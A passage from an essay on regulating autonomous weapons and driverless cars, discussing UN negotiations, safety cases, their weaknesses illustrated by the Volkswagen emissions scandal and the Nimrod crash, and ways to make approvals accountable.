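Countries have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations in favour of a ban. The United States opposes a ban and has argued that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties. The forum works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

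The group's current task is to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Its working text focuses on human judgement and control, and on limits to targets, areas and duration. Twelve years of these talks had not produced a binding rule by autumn 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for more consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. However, the Assembly can't bind states to a treaty they don't join.

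A treaty along these lines would do little to certify performance, but it could make certification easier by limiting what a weapon may do. A weapon that may attack only tanks, within two kilometres of a given point and for the next ten minutes, needs far fewer trials than one that may operate across a province for a day. Cummings's exception for fixed targets works for the same reason.

### Who can check the argument

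Supporters of safety cases rightly point out that no fixed list of test scenarios covers everything a driverless car will meet, and that a list everybody knows invites manufacturers to build for the list. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced their pollution while it lasted, which allowed them to pass. A safety case requires the company to explain why its results would hold outside the test, and it can include evidence that a pass mark does not reflect, such as a near miss or a worrying simulation result.

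Makers' associations like the flexibility, and told the World Forum in June that the approach ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose department contributed to the guidance, welcomed the rules as "uniform performance requirements and testing". The requirements are uniform on paper, but by the drafters' own account the testing isn't, and two authorities could reach different decisions about the same car.

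The most serious objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways it could fail instead. She also complained that there was little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

A safety case can pass review and still miss a fatal hazard. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, and an outside adviser and the defence ministry had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, and that BAE had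 left over 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had been in service for thirty years.

The Nimrod had no neural network, and its hazards were pipes that an engineer could physically inspect. Someone reviewing a driverless car has to judge training data and simulators that belong to the company, with fewer specialists than the company has. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a weak decision in one could put cars on the roads of many others. Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval would need the competence that Regulation 185 demands, and Britain answered that the requirement would apply only to authorities that grant one.

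I don't think this makes the safety case worthless, since the alternative in late 2026 is mostly no argument at all. The reviewer of the low-sun case found a real flaw in it with simple arithmetic. But the result depends heavily on whether a competent person with access to the data and no stake in the answer is trying to prove the case wrong. UL 4600 calls for this kind of independence. Publishing safety cases, with trade secrets removed, would be an easy way to add more critics.

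Manufacturers could also commit to numerical predictions that later events could prove wrong. Suppose a safety case predicts no more than 0.3 injury crashes per million miles. Over the first 10 million miles, the authority should expect at most about three. If it sees eight, either the safety case is wrong or the company has been very unlucky, because the chance of eight or more crashes at the predicted rate is only about one in 80. The authority could suspend the approval on that basis even if it had never understood the network. People would have been hurt by then, so this can't replace scrutiny before approval, but it would gradually show which companies' safety cases can be trusted.

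Such a correction is less likely for weapons. Their reviews are secret, the weapons may go unused for years, and the Pentagon has disclosed little about which ones have been reviewed under Directive 3000.09. Congress receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, required by law until the end of 2029. If those reports included the testers' predictions about each weapon's errors and what then happened in use, a few legislators and their staff could at least compare the two.
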